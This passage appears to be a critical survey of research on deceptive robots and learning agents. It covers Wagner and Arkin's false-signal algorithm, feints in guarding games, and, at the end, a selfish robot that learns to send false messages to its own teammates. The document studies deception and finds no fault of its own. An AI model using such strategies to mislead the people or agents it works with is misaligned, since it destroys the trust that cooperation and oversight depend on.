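The program calculates a number for each condition. "Interdependence" is higher the more each party's result depends on the other's action. "Correspondence" is 1 when the parties' interests coincide and −1 when one party's gain is the other's loss. Wagner and Arkin set the cutoffs so that a situation warrants deception if interdependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below −0.33. They tried the rule on five textbook situations:

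| Situation | Interdependence | Correspondence | Deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
| Trust | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 1.0 | 0.2 | Depends on the payoffs |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both do worse than if they had cooperated. A party would not gain by lying about its own plans, because the other's best action is the same whatever those plans are. A deceiver would have to mislead the other party about the payoffs.

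In the game of chicken, each party chooses between a safe action with middling results and a risky one with extreme results. Chicken has the same two scores as the trust situation, so with these cutoffs the program should return "no" for both. Wagner and Arkin nevertheless treat chicken as a borderline case. They describe the table as preliminary evidence that the rule identifies situations in which people deceive, but they compared the table only with their own account of human behaviour and ran no experiment with people.

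They also tested the rule on 1,000 matrices filled with random numbers. A simulated robot and its opponent, the "mark", each chose the action that was best for itself. Under the rule, 191 of the situations warranted deception. In those, the mark chose from a false matrix that suited the robot. The robot scored significantly higher than one that never deceived, even when the deception worked only 80% of the time.

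Wagner and Arkin conclude that a robot benefits from recognising when to deceive. However, the simulation gave the mark the false matrix directly, which left out the hard part of deceiving. It also included no robot that deceived in all 1,000 situations, so it doesn't show whether choosing the right 191 was better than deceiving every time.

### Finding a false signal

In the hide-and-seek game, the hider picks one of three corridors at random and the seeker can search only one. The seeker's points are:

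| | Hider on the left | Hider in the centre | Hider on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker searches left | +10 | −10 | −10 |
| Seeker searches centre | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Seeker searches right | −10 | −10 | +10 |

The hider's points are the same with the signs reversed, so the situation easily meets both conditions for deception. Suppose the hider has chosen the left corridor. It then goes through these steps:

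1. **Check the situation.** The program confirms that the hider's result depends on the seeker and that their interests conflict.
2. **Set a target.** The program finds the seeker's most harmful action, which is searching left. It works out a false set of payoffs in which that action looks bad and the others look good, by subtracting 20 points from the first and adding 20 to each of the others.
3. **Consult the partner model.** This is the hider's internal representation of the seeker's possible actions and preferences. For each false signal that it could send, the program predicts how the signal would change the payoffs the seeker expects.
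4. **Send the best signal.** The program chooses the signal whose predicted effect comes closest to the target.
5. **Hide.** The hider goes to the left corridor, and the seeker then chooses where to search.

The hider has to send the signal before the seeker chooses, since tracks that appear afterwards can't influence the search.

The third step uses Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. In one example, the hider could leave a false heat source, sound and set of tracks in the right-hand corridor. Wagner and Arkin calculate that a seeker perceiving all three would put the probability of the hider being in that corridor at 93.1%, and in each of the others at 3.45%.

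These figures would result if each clue were three times as likely to appear in the hider's corridor as in either of the others. Three clues would then make the right-hand corridor 27 times (3 × 3 × 3) as likely as each alternative, which gives it a probability of 27/29, or 0.931. With only one clue, the probability would be 3/5, or 60%, still enough to send the seeker there.

The seeker's expected payoff for searching on the right is then 0.931 × 10 − 0.069 × 10, or about 8.6 points. A simplified version of the comparison looks like this:

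| Seeker's action | True payoff | Payoff the hider aims for | Payoff expected after clues on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search left | +10 | −10 | −9.3 |
| Search centre | −10 | +10 | −9.3 |
| Search right | −10 | +10 | +8.6 |

The last two columns don't match for the centre corridor, but this doesn't matter because the seeker can only search one place. The program measures the mismatch as a distance, treating the payoffs as coordinates. Here the distance is about 19 for clues on the right and about 33 for clues on the left, where the hider is. Clues in the centre would work as well as clues on the right.

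### How much the hider needed to know

Wagner and Arkin wanted to know whether a hider with a better partner model would deceive more successfully. They tested this in MissionLab, a robot simulator developed in Arkin's laboratory. Seekers could have any combination of an infrared sensor, a microphone and a camera, or no sensors at all, which gave eight kinds of seeker. A false heat source would fool only a seeker with an infrared sensor, a false sound only one with a microphone, and false tracks only one with a camera.

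Before each game, the hider could ask the seeker up to three yes-or-no questions about its sensors. The seeker always answered truthfully, though a real opponent would have little reason to. Wagner and Arkin used the questions as a substitute for letting the hider see which sensors the seeker carried. The deception succeeded in 78% of runs with no questions and 95% with three.

Most of this improvement follows from the design. Suppose the hider sends one false signal, and the seeker follows any signal it perceives and otherwise guesses. Half of the seekers have any given sensor. A hider that knows nothing about the seeker should fool it half the time and escape by luck in two thirds of the remaining cases, for a total of 83%. A hider that knows every sensor can fool seven of the eight kinds of seeker and should escape the eighth by luck two times in three, for a total of 96%. Both figures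 are close to the reported ones. The better partner model mainly stopped the hider from sending signals that the seeker couldn't perceive.

Wagner and Arkin report 30 runs for each number of questions, but neither 78% nor 95% is a possible result from 30 runs. Their margins of error, ±5 and ±3 percentage points, are also too narrow for 30 runs. The percentages and margins would both fit 240 runs, 30 with each of the eight kinds of seeker.

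They chose not to compare their method of deception with another. They argued that, because the field had no established benchmarks, even a significant improvement might only mean that the other method was weak. But the seekers without sensors provide a useful comparison. The hider escaped them about 66% of the time, as expected if the seekers were guessing, and escaped seekers with a sensor significantly more often.

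The strict definition of deception requires this comparison, and the seekers that perceived something did worse than those that perceived nothing. However, the simulation made this result almost inevitable. A seeker's sensors could detect the false signal but no genuine trace of the hider, so more sensors could only make it do worse.

### A false trail of coloured markers

The physical experiment used WowWee's Rovio, a small wheeled robot with a webcam, as both the hider and the seeker. Blue, red and green markers stood along the paths to three hiding places, and a robot driving past typically knocked over one or more. The fallen markers formed a trail that the seeker could see with its camera.

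Before the trials, each robot drove to each hiding place ten times and recorded which markers fell:

| Destination | Hider's trips: blue, red, green | Seeker's trips: blue, red, green |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 80%, 50%, 0% | 70%, 10%, 0% |
| Centre | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0%, 50%, 10% |
| Right | 10%, 10%, 20% | 0%, 0%, 20% |

The seeker used its own figures to work out where the hider was most likely to be. Suppose only the red marker has been knocked over. The chance of this pattern is 0.3 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.03, if the hider went left, and 1 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, if it went to the centre. The chance is zero if the hider went right, because the seeker had never knocked over the red marker on that path. The probability that the hider is in the centre is therefore 0.45/0.48, or 94%.

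Wagner and Arkin present this 94% as the hider's expectation, but the hider's figures give about 85%. The difference doesn't affect the hider's choice, because the red marker points to the centre in both cases.

The hider laid a false trail by driving towards one hiding place, knocking over the markers on the way, and then turning off to another. The deception worked in 15 of 20 trials. In two of the five failures, the hider tried to knock over the red marker and missed. In the other three, it accidentally knocked over a marker that gave away where it was going.

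A seeker choosing at random would miss the hider two thirds of the time, so the hider would succeed in about 13 of 20 trials without any deception. It would succeed in 15 or more about 30% of the times the 20 trials were run, so the overall result is too weak to show that the false trails helped.

The evidence is stronger when limited to the trials in which the markers fell as planned. The hider produced the wrong pattern in seven trials and escaped in two of those by luck. In the other 13, the seeker went to the wrong place every time. A seeker that was guessing would do that in only about one of every 200 sets of 13 trials. The false trail misled the seeker, but the hider often failed to lay it. The hider had knocked over the red marker on all ten practice trips to the centre, but missed it at least twice in the trials.

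Wagner and Arkin ran no trials with a trail that led to the hider, but their figures allow an estimate. It assumes that the hider stayed in the place it first drove towards, and that the markers fell independently and as often as on its practice trips. The seeker would then have found it about 80% of the time on the left, always in the centre, and 81% of the time on the right. On average, the hider would have escaped only 13% of the time, so turning off the path was clearly better than giving away its position.

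Leaving no trail is harder to assess because the seeker also used the fact that no markers had fallen. Robots rarely knocked anything over on the way to the right-hand place, so the seeker would search there if all three markers were standing. A hider that could avoid every marker and never hid on the right would have misled the seeker every time and escaped, without leaving any false marks.

The seeker also made mistakes because it had never encountered a false trail. It had learned what fallen markers meant from its own trips, all of which ended where they seemed to be heading, and it didn't learn from the 20 trials. If it had known that the hider never hid where the trail pointed, it could have picked one of the other two places. The hider would then have escaped only half the time, less often than if the seeker had guessed among all three. Wagner and Arkin avoided repeated play because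 they didn't want the experiment to become a contest between learning programs, and they left the seeker's model of the hider for later work.

### What the robots learned

The hider made 30 practice trips and learned which markers it tended to knock over on each path. The seeker learned the same about its own trips. The hider then used what it had learned to choose a pattern of fallen markers that would suggest the wrong hiding place.

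Wagner and Arkin supplied almost everything else. They gave the hider its three possible actions, the payoffs of plus and minus 10, the partner model and the procedure for choosing a false signal. They also programmed it to drive towards one hiding place and then turn off to another. The robot did not discover that it could benefit from a false trail, and its success or failure in one trial did not change what it did in the next. Wagner and Arkin write that "the question of how the deceiver learns to act deceitfully remains open".

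Every trial had the same payoffs, which always warranted deception. The experiment therefore tested how well the hiding robot could deceive, but not whether it could tell when deception was appropriate.

Georgia Tech's September 2010 press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, gave a broader impression of the work. It quoted Arkin saying that the algorithms let a robot determine whether to deceive "a human or other intelligent machine". The procedure could in principle use a partner model of a person, but both players in the experiment were robots, and the hider could choose from only a few patterns of markers.

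### Military funding and the ethics of deceptive robots

The US Office of Naval Research paid for the hide-and-seek work, and Arkin says in *The Ethics of Robotic Deception* that it was intended for military use. He suggests that deception might also be justified to calm a panicking victim during a rescue, but he takes no overall position on whether robots should be able to deceive. He warns that researchers had no guidelines and that people might eventually be unable to trust their own devices. Critics thought he and Wagner had already gone too far. Arkin quotes Tiku, who called their work a "foolhardy experiment" and a display of hubris in New York Magazine. The robot was hardly dangerous, but the criticism also applies to developing such methods for the military before anyone had agreed on limits.

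### False visits to empty caches

Arkin's laboratory then turned to animals for ideas. Tree squirrels store food in scattered caches and return to check on it. Biologists have observed that when a possible thief is nearby, a squirrel may visit empty caches instead. In *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot*, Shim and Arkin (2012) programmed a simulated robot to do the same.

The robot collected items and stored them in three caches. It then patrolled the caches, visiting those with more items more often and staying one second for each item. If one cache held 10 items and the others held one each, a robot leaving a small cache went to the large one about nine times in ten. When it detected a competitor, it switched to patrolling three empty places, choosing among them with equal probability.

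The competitor wandered around until it found the robot, then timed how long the robot stayed in one spot. If the stay exceeded a threshold set by the researchers, the competitor treated the spot as a cache and went there to steal. Shim and Arkin ran 30 simulations with the false visits and 30 without. The competitor took an average of 10.4 minutes to start stealing when the robot made false visits and 7.69 minutes when it didn't, a statistically significant difference.

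The false visits may not have caused all of this delay. A robot that visits empty caches in front of a competitor also stops visiting the full ones, so it withholds information as well as sending a false signal. Shim and Arkin did not test a robot that stayed away from all the caches while the competitor was present. If that had delayed the thief just as long, the robot would have gained only by hiding information, much as most of the unrelated Lausanne robots did by keeping their lights off near the food.

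The paper reports only simulations and leaves real robots for future work. IEEE Spectrum nonetheless described the behaviour as running on "a small mobile robot", and wrote that Arkin's group was teaching robots to learn deception from squirrels. Shim and Arkin specified when the simulated robot should start making false visits and how it should choose among the empty places, so it learned nothing about deceiving.

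Arkin told IEEE Spectrum that robots guarding ammunition or supplies could use the method to gain time until reinforcements arrived. A delay of less than three minutes might be useful for that, but the simulated competitor was easy to fool because it kept no record of places it had found empty and didn't account for possible deception.

### Bluffing in a mob

Arabian babblers, birds of the Israeli desert, gather in mobs to drive predators away. A weak bird that joins a mob may appear stronger than it is. Davis (2012), in *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, used this behaviour as a model for robots that bluff.

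The simulations drew on a 1993 version of the handicap principle by the biologists Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen, in which some bluffing can persist without making the signals worthless. A weak bird must weigh the benefit of helping to drive the predator off against the risk of getting caught.

Georgia Tech reported that, in the simulations, bluffing was worthwhile when it brought the mob up to the minimum size needed to make the predator leave. Suppose the minimum is six birds. If five strong birds have gathered, a weak bird can bring the mob up to six by joining. If only two have gathered, the weak bird runs a risk without driving the predator off, and if eight have gathered, the mob will succeed without it.

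Georgia Tech suggested that a robot low on power or out of ammunition could bluff in the same way. But the simulations tested when bluffing would be worthwhile, and no robot had to make a predator believe its bluff. A military opponent might also be able to tell which robots were still firing.

### Teams with shills

Arkin's later work used teams of deceivers. A shill is an accomplice who pretends to be an ordinary member of a crowd, like the "players" at a rigged street game who encourage others to bet. In *Push and Pull*, a Beijing conference paper, Pettinati and Arkin (2019) studied whether robot shills could help lead another team of robots to a place where that team would be at a disadvantage.

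In the simulations, a group of marks had to travel 200 metres from a starting area to a goal. A "pusher" approached from behind and drove them away, while shills started among them and then headed for the goal. Each mark ignored the deceivers until it saw enough robots either urging it to move or already responding. Half of the marks needed to see one such robot, and the others needed to see two. A mark then moved away from the pusher and towards the nearest shill.

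Pettinati and Arkin ran 20 trials under each set of conditions, with these average results:

| Deceiving team | 4 marks, open ground | 4 marks, large obstacle | 12 marks, open ground | 12 marks, large obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One shill | 21% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Pusher and one shill | 100% | 79% | 46% | 42% |
| Pusher and two shills | 93% | 58% | 58% | 44% |

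The percentages are the share of marks that reached the goal within 2,000 time steps. A pusher on its own split the group and then got stuck between the marks. Shills on their own left most of the marks behind. A pusher and shills together did much better, though they never brought all 12 marks to the goal in any trial. With four marks and no large obstacle, a second shill slowed the group down, apparently because it made the marks spread out.

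The researchers also ran three demonstrations on physical robots, each with three marks and one pusher. Without a shill, the marks split up and the pusher drove only one to the goal. With one or two shills, the marks moved smoothly to the goal. The researchers ran each setup once, which is enough to show that the program works on real machines but not to measure how reliably. The US National Science Foundation funded this project.

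It is doubtful how much of this was deception. The marks were programmed to follow the nearest shill once they reached their threshold, so the shills did not have to pass as ordinary team members or convince the marks of anything. Pettinati and Arkin write that the shills' call might falsely indicate safety or something interesting, but the call had no such meaning in the simulation. The goal was also just a location, and the marks lost no points by reaching it.

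In *Wolves in Sheep’s Clothing*, Pettinati, Arkin and Krishnan changed the shills so that marks could no longer distinguish them from other marks. Each mark responded to fast-moving robots and joined them once it had seen enough. A leader headed straight for the goal, while the shills stayed with the group and encouraged others to follow.

When every mark had a threshold of one or two, the leader usually brought nearly all of them to the goal, and shills made no significant difference. The researchers then tried 12 marks with thresholds ranging from one to seven. Only one had a threshold of one, so the leader alone could at first attract only that mark. If that mark failed to follow, or the others didn't see it, the movement stopped. With two shills, three robots were moving from the beginning, enough to attract the five marks with thresholds of three or less. Those five could then help attract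 the rest.

The results on open ground fitted this explanation. The median share of marks that reached the goal was zero with no shills, 42% with one and 100% with two, in ten trials each. The method worked only if the shills gave more weight to following the leader than to staying with the group. Otherwise, the crowd's pull could cancel the leader's, and the whole group often stopped just short of the goal.

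The marks treated fast movement as a sign of something worth following, and the shills exploited this by moving fast for a different reason. This is closer to deception than the shills' call in the previous study, though Pettinati and colleagues had again written the rule that made the marks respond. The method failed when there was a large obstacle. The median fell to zero even with two shills, because the shills often lost sight of the leader and stalled behind the obstacle with the marks.

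## Teams that learn to mislead an opponent by how they move, 2017 to 2026

Wagner and Arkin wrote the procedure their hiding robot used to deceive, and Arkin's shills also followed rules. From 2017, other researchers specified only a reward, and simulated teams learned by trial and error how to keep an opponent from finding something.

The Lausanne experiments selected robots only by their total score. Reinforcement learning typically gives an agent a reward at every time step, so a good move can count in its favour even if the rest of the trial goes badly.

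These robots also give information away through their position, which they can't turn off the way a Lausanne robot could turn off its lamp to hide the food fairly well. *Deception in Differential Games* (2024) describes this difficulty for attackers facing a gun turret. A vehicle's path reveals both where it is going and how well it can move, so hiding either may mean accepting a worse position. For example, an attacker pretending to be slow has to move slowly and loses ground while it does so.

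### Why it pays to cover both landmarks

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced a task called "physical deception" that several later papers reuse. Cooperating agents move around a flat simulated surface with as many landmarks as there are agents. The cooperating agents' inputs identify one landmark as the target. A lone adversary also has to reach the target, but it must infer which landmark it is from the way the others move. The agents are moving discs, so they are robots only in a loose sense.

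As *Coding for Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the team's reward depends on how close its nearest member is to the target, and the team pays a penalty that depends on how close the adversary is. With equal weight on the two parts,

*team reward* = *D* − *m*

where *D* is the adversary's distance from the target and *m* is the distance of the nearest team member. The adversary's own reward is −*D*, so it does best by reaching the target.

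Suppose there are two agents and two landmarks that are 2 metres apart. The adversary goes to whichever landmark both agents go to, so if they split up, it has to guess.

| Where the two agents go | *m* | Average *D* | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One to each landmark | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both to the other landmark | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two agents do best by splitting up. The adversary can't improve its average by waiting halfway between the landmarks, because it is then 1 metre from the target every time. Sending both agents to the wrong landmark gains nothing even when the adversary follows them, and once the adversary has learned to go the other way, the team's reward drops to −2.

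This result depends on *m* being only the nearest agent's distance, which leaves the second agent free to act as a decoy. If *m* were the team's average distance, splitting up would make *m* equal to 1 and the team reward 0, no better than sending both agents to the target.

The task also rewards the team directly for the adversary's mistakes, which the Lausanne robots' scoring did not do. That is reasonable for a contest, where the opponent's failure is part of winning, but it means the task can't show that agents would develop deception without such a reward.

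### A critic that sees every agent

Learning to split up is harder than it looks from the table, because each agent's best move depends on a teammate that is also learning. Suppose the teammate goes to the target 30% of the time and to the other landmark 70% of the time. The first agent then earns 0.7 on average by going to the target and 0.3 by going to the other landmark, so it learns to prefer the target. If the teammate later starts going to the target 80% of the time, those averages become 0.2 and 0.8, and that preference is wrong.

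Lowe and colleagues dealt with this by giving each agent a "critic", a second neural network that estimates how much reward the agent will go on to receive. Training works like this:

1. Every agent, including the adversary, chooses an action based on its own observations. The training program stores all the observations, actions and rewards.
2. The program adjusts each agent's critic to predict that agent's rewards. The critic receives the observations and actions of all the agents as input.
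3. The program adjusts each agent's controller to favour actions that its critic rates more highly, given what the other agents did.
4. After training, the program no longer needs the critics, and each agent acts on its own observations.

In the example, a critic that receives only the first agent's action has to average over the teammate's actions, and that average keeps shifting. A critic that receives both actions can learn that splitting up is worth 1 and staying together is worth 0. Those values stay the same however often the teammate goes to each landmark, as long as the adversary doesn't change its behavior. The adversary is learning too, but the critic also receives its actions.

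Each agent has its own critic, trained on that agent's reward, so the method works for opponents as well as teammates. Lowe and colleagues called it MADDPG, after DDPG, an existing algorithm in which the critic uses only its own agent's observations and actions.

### How often the adversary found the target

Lowe and colleagues trained teams and adversaries with both methods and recorded how often each side got within a small distance of the target:

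| Team's method | Adversary's method | Two landmarks: team | Two landmarks: adversary | Four landmarks: team | Four landmarks: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% | 81.5% | 28.3% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% | 69.6% | 19.8% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% | 35.7% | 32.1% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% | 18.4% | 35.5% |

Teams trained with MADDPG learned to spread out over the landmarks. Teams trained with DDPG did much worse. With four landmarks, the DDPG adversary reached the target about twice as often as the DDPG team, even though only the team knew which landmark was the target.

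An adversary that sees nothing and picks a landmark at random would be right half the time with two landmarks and a quarter of the time with four. When both sides used MADDPG, the adversary reached the target 28.3% of the time with four landmarks, which is close to chance. With two landmarks it reached the target 39.2% of the time, which is below chance, but an adversary that hovers between the landmarks never counts as reaching the target, even though its average reward is as good as if it had guessed. The DDPG adversary's 16.4% could mean that the team misled it, or just that it had learned to move badly. Lowe and colleagues did not include an adversary that was blind to the other agents, which would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

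Agents trained against one opponent may learn to exploit its habits and then fail when the opponent changes. To prevent this, researchers tried training each agent as a small collection of controllers and picking one at random for each trial. These collections generally beat single controllers in competitive tasks.

Later algorithms have scored higher on physical deception. In *Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Control with Relative Entropy Regularization* (2023), a method called MACDPP earned an average return of 47.0, while MADDPG's was near zero. But returns are sums of rewards, so they don't measure how often the adversary chose the wrong landmark or how capable it was.

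### Is spreading out deception?

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Actor-Critic with Generative Inference* (2019) tested the same task with agents that could see only a short distance. It describes the agents as deceiving the adversary by covering both landmarks to hide which one is correct, so it combines two descriptions, deceiving and hiding, that Mitri kept separate for the Lausanne robots.

Some researchers use a definition of deception that covers both. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the one given by the military strategists Bell and Whaley, who define deception as distorting perceived reality by "showing the false" or "hiding the true". They say most deceptive plans combine the two.

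A well-trained team in the physical deception task mostly hides which landmark is the target. If there is always one agent at each landmark, the agents' positions don't reveal the target, and the adversary has to guess. It does no worse than if it had seen nothing, so this isn't deception under the narrower definitions used for animals.

The decoy agent complicates this because it has no reason to be at the wrong landmark except its effect on the adversary. Its position is therefore a signal, whereas the position of the agent at the target is at most a cue. Early in training, when agents may still tend to gather at the target, a decoy could well send a false signal to an adversary that has learned to follow the group. The adversary would then learn to stop following, and the false signal would become uninformative, like the lights in the two-corner example.

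Hiding also takes teamwork here, because an agent standing at the target can only become uninformative if another agent stands somewhere else.

A single robot can hide its goal by taking an ambiguous path. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) distinguishes this from what it calls exaggeration, in which the robot heads for a false goal first. On an ambiguous path, the robot stays equally far from the true and false goals and turns towards the true one only at the end. In 500 simulated trials of each type, the false goal moved at either 0.4 or 2 grid units per time step, and the robots adjusted their paths to follow it. A planning algorithm calculated these paths, so the robots did not learn them, but the two types correspond to hiding the true and showing the false.

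*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the ambiguous approach to a group in which one agent is important and the others are decoys. An adversary watches their behavior and estimates which one matters most. In simulations without deception, it identified the important agent. When the agents' policies gave enough weight to deception, the adversary rated the important agent and the chosen decoys about equally, which left it uncertain but not necessarily wrong.

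### Training a team to cover first and deceive later

Ghiya and Sycara (2020), in *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, came closer to deception in the strict sense, mainly because their adversary followed a fixed rule instead of learning. It moved towards whichever landmark had a team member closest to it.

They represented the agents and landmarks as a graph, with a node for each and links between those that interact. Each agent's controller goes through these steps:

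1. It encodes the agent's own position and velocity.
2. It combines the positions of all the landmarks into a summary of fixed size, giving more weight to some landmarks than to others. It does the same for opponents.
3. It sends a message based on this information to each teammate.
4. It weighs the messages that arrive from teammates and chooses an acceleration.

All team members share one set of weights. The summaries stay the same size however many landmarks or opponents there are, so the same network can control a larger team. Ghiya and Sycara used this to add agents gradually during training, although their published results cover only teams of two and three.

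The researchers first rewarded the team only for keeping the adversary away from the target, but the agents did not settle on any sensible behaviour. This is probably because an agent gains nothing by moving towards a decoy landmark unless the adversary responds, and the adversary has nothing consistent to respond to while the team moves at random.

Ghiya and Sycara therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, they rewarded agents for covering all the landmarks, with one agent at each. Once the agents did this reliably, the researchers gradually added the deception reward. They tested four sets of weights, averaging the results over 30 trials:

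| Weights: coverage, deception | Two agents: steps with landmarks covered | Two agents: adversary selects target | Three agents: steps with landmarks covered | Three agents: adversary selects target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 38.5 | 19.8 | 37.4 | 11.3 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 36.0 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 29.2 | 14.5 | 28.8 | 9.3 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 14.4 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

With equal weights, training failed again.

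As the deception reward increased, the adversary chose the target less often. The agent assigned to the target had learned to stop just short of it. If that agent is 0.15 from the target and its teammate is 0.05 from the other landmark, the adversary follows its rule and goes to the other landmark.

Following the agents seems to have left the adversary worse off than guessing, as the strict definition requires. The selection figures appear to count time steps. If so, each trial with two agents lasted at least 39 steps, since the agents covered the landmarks for 38.5 on average. An adversary choosing between two landmarks at random would then have selected the target in at least 19.5 steps, compared with the 11.6 that Ghiya and Sycara report at the highest deception weight. With three agents, random choice would give at least 12.7 steps, compared with the reported 8.5.

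But the adversary's movements changed little. Its average distance from the target rose only from 0.77 to 0.85 with two agents and from 0.93 to 0.94 with three, and it spent only one or two steps very close to the target whatever the weights. Ghiya and Sycara take the falling number of steps near the target as further evidence of deception, but with three agents that number barely changed, from 1.2 with the lowest deception weight to 1.23 with the highest.

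A learning adversary would probably have overcome this deception. If one agent always stays back from its landmark, that landmark is the target, and an adversary that learned this pattern could identify the target more easily than if the team had covered both landmarks equally. Ghiya and Sycara also experimented with a learning adversary, but they published results only for the fixed one and left the rest for future work.

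### Feints in guarding games

In pursuit and territory-guarding games, an invader tries to reach a target before a guard can stop it. The invader can mislead the guard by starting towards one target and then switching to another. This feint lengthens the invader's route, so it helps only if the guard loses more by responding than the invader loses by turning.

Suppose a guard stands halfway between two targets that are 6 metres apart. An invader starts 5 metres from each target, moves at the same speed as the guard, and wins if it reaches either target before the guard does. If it runs straight for the left-hand target, it loses, because it has 5 metres to cover and the guard has 3. But if it runs 2 metres towards the left-hand target and the guard runs left too, the invader can then turn towards the right-hand target and win, because it has 4.8 metres to go and the guard has 5.

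A more patient guard would defeat this feint by staying in the middle until the invader is 3 metres from one of the targets, which still leaves the guard time to get there. No feint can beat an ideal guard in this example. The targets are 6 metres apart, so the invader's distances to the two always add up to at least 6 metres, and there is always a spot between the targets where the guard is at least as close to each one as the invader is. The feint works only because the guard moves too early, so the value of a learned feint depends heavily on how well the guard has learned to respond.

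*A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) reached a similar result using game theory, without training robots. An evader headed for one of several possible targets while avoiding a pursuer that did not know which one it had chosen. Misleading the pursuer about the target at the start had much less effect if the pursuer kept updating its beliefs with Bayes' rule.

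Suppose a pursuer is initially 90% sure that the evader's goal is the left-hand target. Suppose also that each step to the right is three times as likely if the goal is the right-hand target. After two steps to the right, the pursuer considers both targets equally likely. After four, it is 90% sure of the right-hand one, so the false belief gives the evader only a few steps' advantage.

In Huang and Zhu's game, the pursuer could hide something as well, namely how sharply it could manoeuvre. A clumsy pursuer could benefit from posing as an agile one, but an agile pursuer gained nothing by seeming clumsy.

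Asgharnia, Schwartz and Atia (2022), in *Learning Deception Using Fuzzy Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, applied reinforcement learning to a game with one invader and several defenders. Mareddy and Maity (2025), in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, trained a robber and a police officer to play against each other on a grid with false targets, obstacles and goals that could move. They added rewards that encouraged the robber to deceive and the officer to infer where the robber was really going.

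Training both sides makes it less likely that the robber merely exploits a poor opponent, although Mareddy and Maity still rewarded deception itself. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison and colleagues (2022) went further by rewarding software agents for manipulating other players' beliefs in a game of secret loyalties. The agents performed better as a result.

A learning opponent may also meet the same deceiver many times, a situation Wagner and Arkin avoided in their hide-and-seek experiment. A misleading path that works once may then give the robot away if it uses the path again. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) addresses this problem.

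### Feints on physical robots

Gou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported the most direct test of learned feints on hardware in *Modeling Deception in Multi-Robot Target-Attacker-Defender Game via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Attacking robots tried to reach targets while evading defenders, and could switch targets as they moved. The games ranged from one attacker, one defender and two targets to three attackers, four defenders and six targets.

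Gou and colleagues divided each attacker's control into two levels. Reinforcement learning handled the deceptive strategy, and a separate method from control theory calculated how the robot should move. This makes the learning problem much smaller, because a policy that chooses targets can feint by switching targets once. A policy that had to learn feints through individual wheel movements would need a long run of well-chosen actions before its first feint succeeded.

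The reward combined hitting, belief-switch and position-advantage rewards, according to the team's project page. The researchers designed it to encourage deception, as Mareddy and Maity had done with the robber's reward. They report that it greatly improved training.

In simulation, deception improved the attackers' success rate by over 70% on average, compared with strategies that did not use it. This could be a relative increase, for example from 40% to 68%, or a much larger increase in percentage points. Some of the improvement may also have come from the freedom to switch targets, because an attacker can exploit the gap when a defender drifts out of position, even if it did not cause the gap. A comparison with attackers that switched targets only in response to such gaps would show how much the feints contributed.

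Gou and colleagues also tried the method on real omnidirectional robots, which can move in any direction without turning first. They report that it was effective, but the project page gives success figures only for the simulations. The choice of robot probably helped the attackers. An omnidirectional robot can abandon a feint almost immediately, while a robot that steers like a car has to turn in a curve, which takes longer and gives the defenders more time to notice.

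## Robots that learn to send false messages to teammates, 2020 to 2026

A defender in a guarding game can learn to discount an opponent's movements, because the opponent gains by misleading it. Robots on the same team have much less reason to discount one another's messages. Each robot sees only its own surroundings, so the team does best if every robot acts on what the others report. This means that one robot sending false reports can mislead the rest of the team.

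In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a team of simulated robots to share information and then gave one of them a selfish reward. That robot learned to send its teammates false information.

### Messages made of numbers

The robots moved on a grid, and each could see only the cells around it. They communicated through a graph neural network, which links any two robots that are within range of each other. At every time step, each robot does the following:

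1. It turns what it knows, such as nearby obstacles and the cells it has already visited, into a list of numbers, which is its message.
2. It sends the message to its neighbours. They add up the messages they receive and pass the totals on, so information can travel over several hops.
3. It multiplies the total from each hop by a set of learned weights and adds the results together.
4. It feeds the combined numbers into another neural network, which chooses a move.

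If each message is a single number, the third step comes to

*combined number* = *h*₀*x* + *h*₁*s*₁ + *h*₂*s*₂ + …

where *x* is the robot's own message, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the totals that reach it over one and two hops, and the *h*'s are the weights.

Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a line, with A and C in range of B but not of each other. Their messages are 2, 4 and 6, and the weights are 1 for a robot's own message, 0.5 for its one-hop total and 0.25 for its two-hop total. A's one-hop total is 4. Its two-hop total is 8, because B relays A's own message back to it along with C's. The combined number is 2 + 2 + 2, or 6. If C sends −6 instead, A's combined number falls to 3, even though A receives no message directly from C.

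Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers the robots send each other. Training adjusts all the weights together until the messages help the team, and each message then means whatever it usually occurs with. Such a message can be false by Searcy and Nowicki's definition.

### Why a selfish robot gains by lying

Blumenkamp and Prorok first trained every robot to increase the team's total reward. They then replaced one robot with a selfish one and trained it to increase only its own reward, keeping the teammates' controllers fixed.

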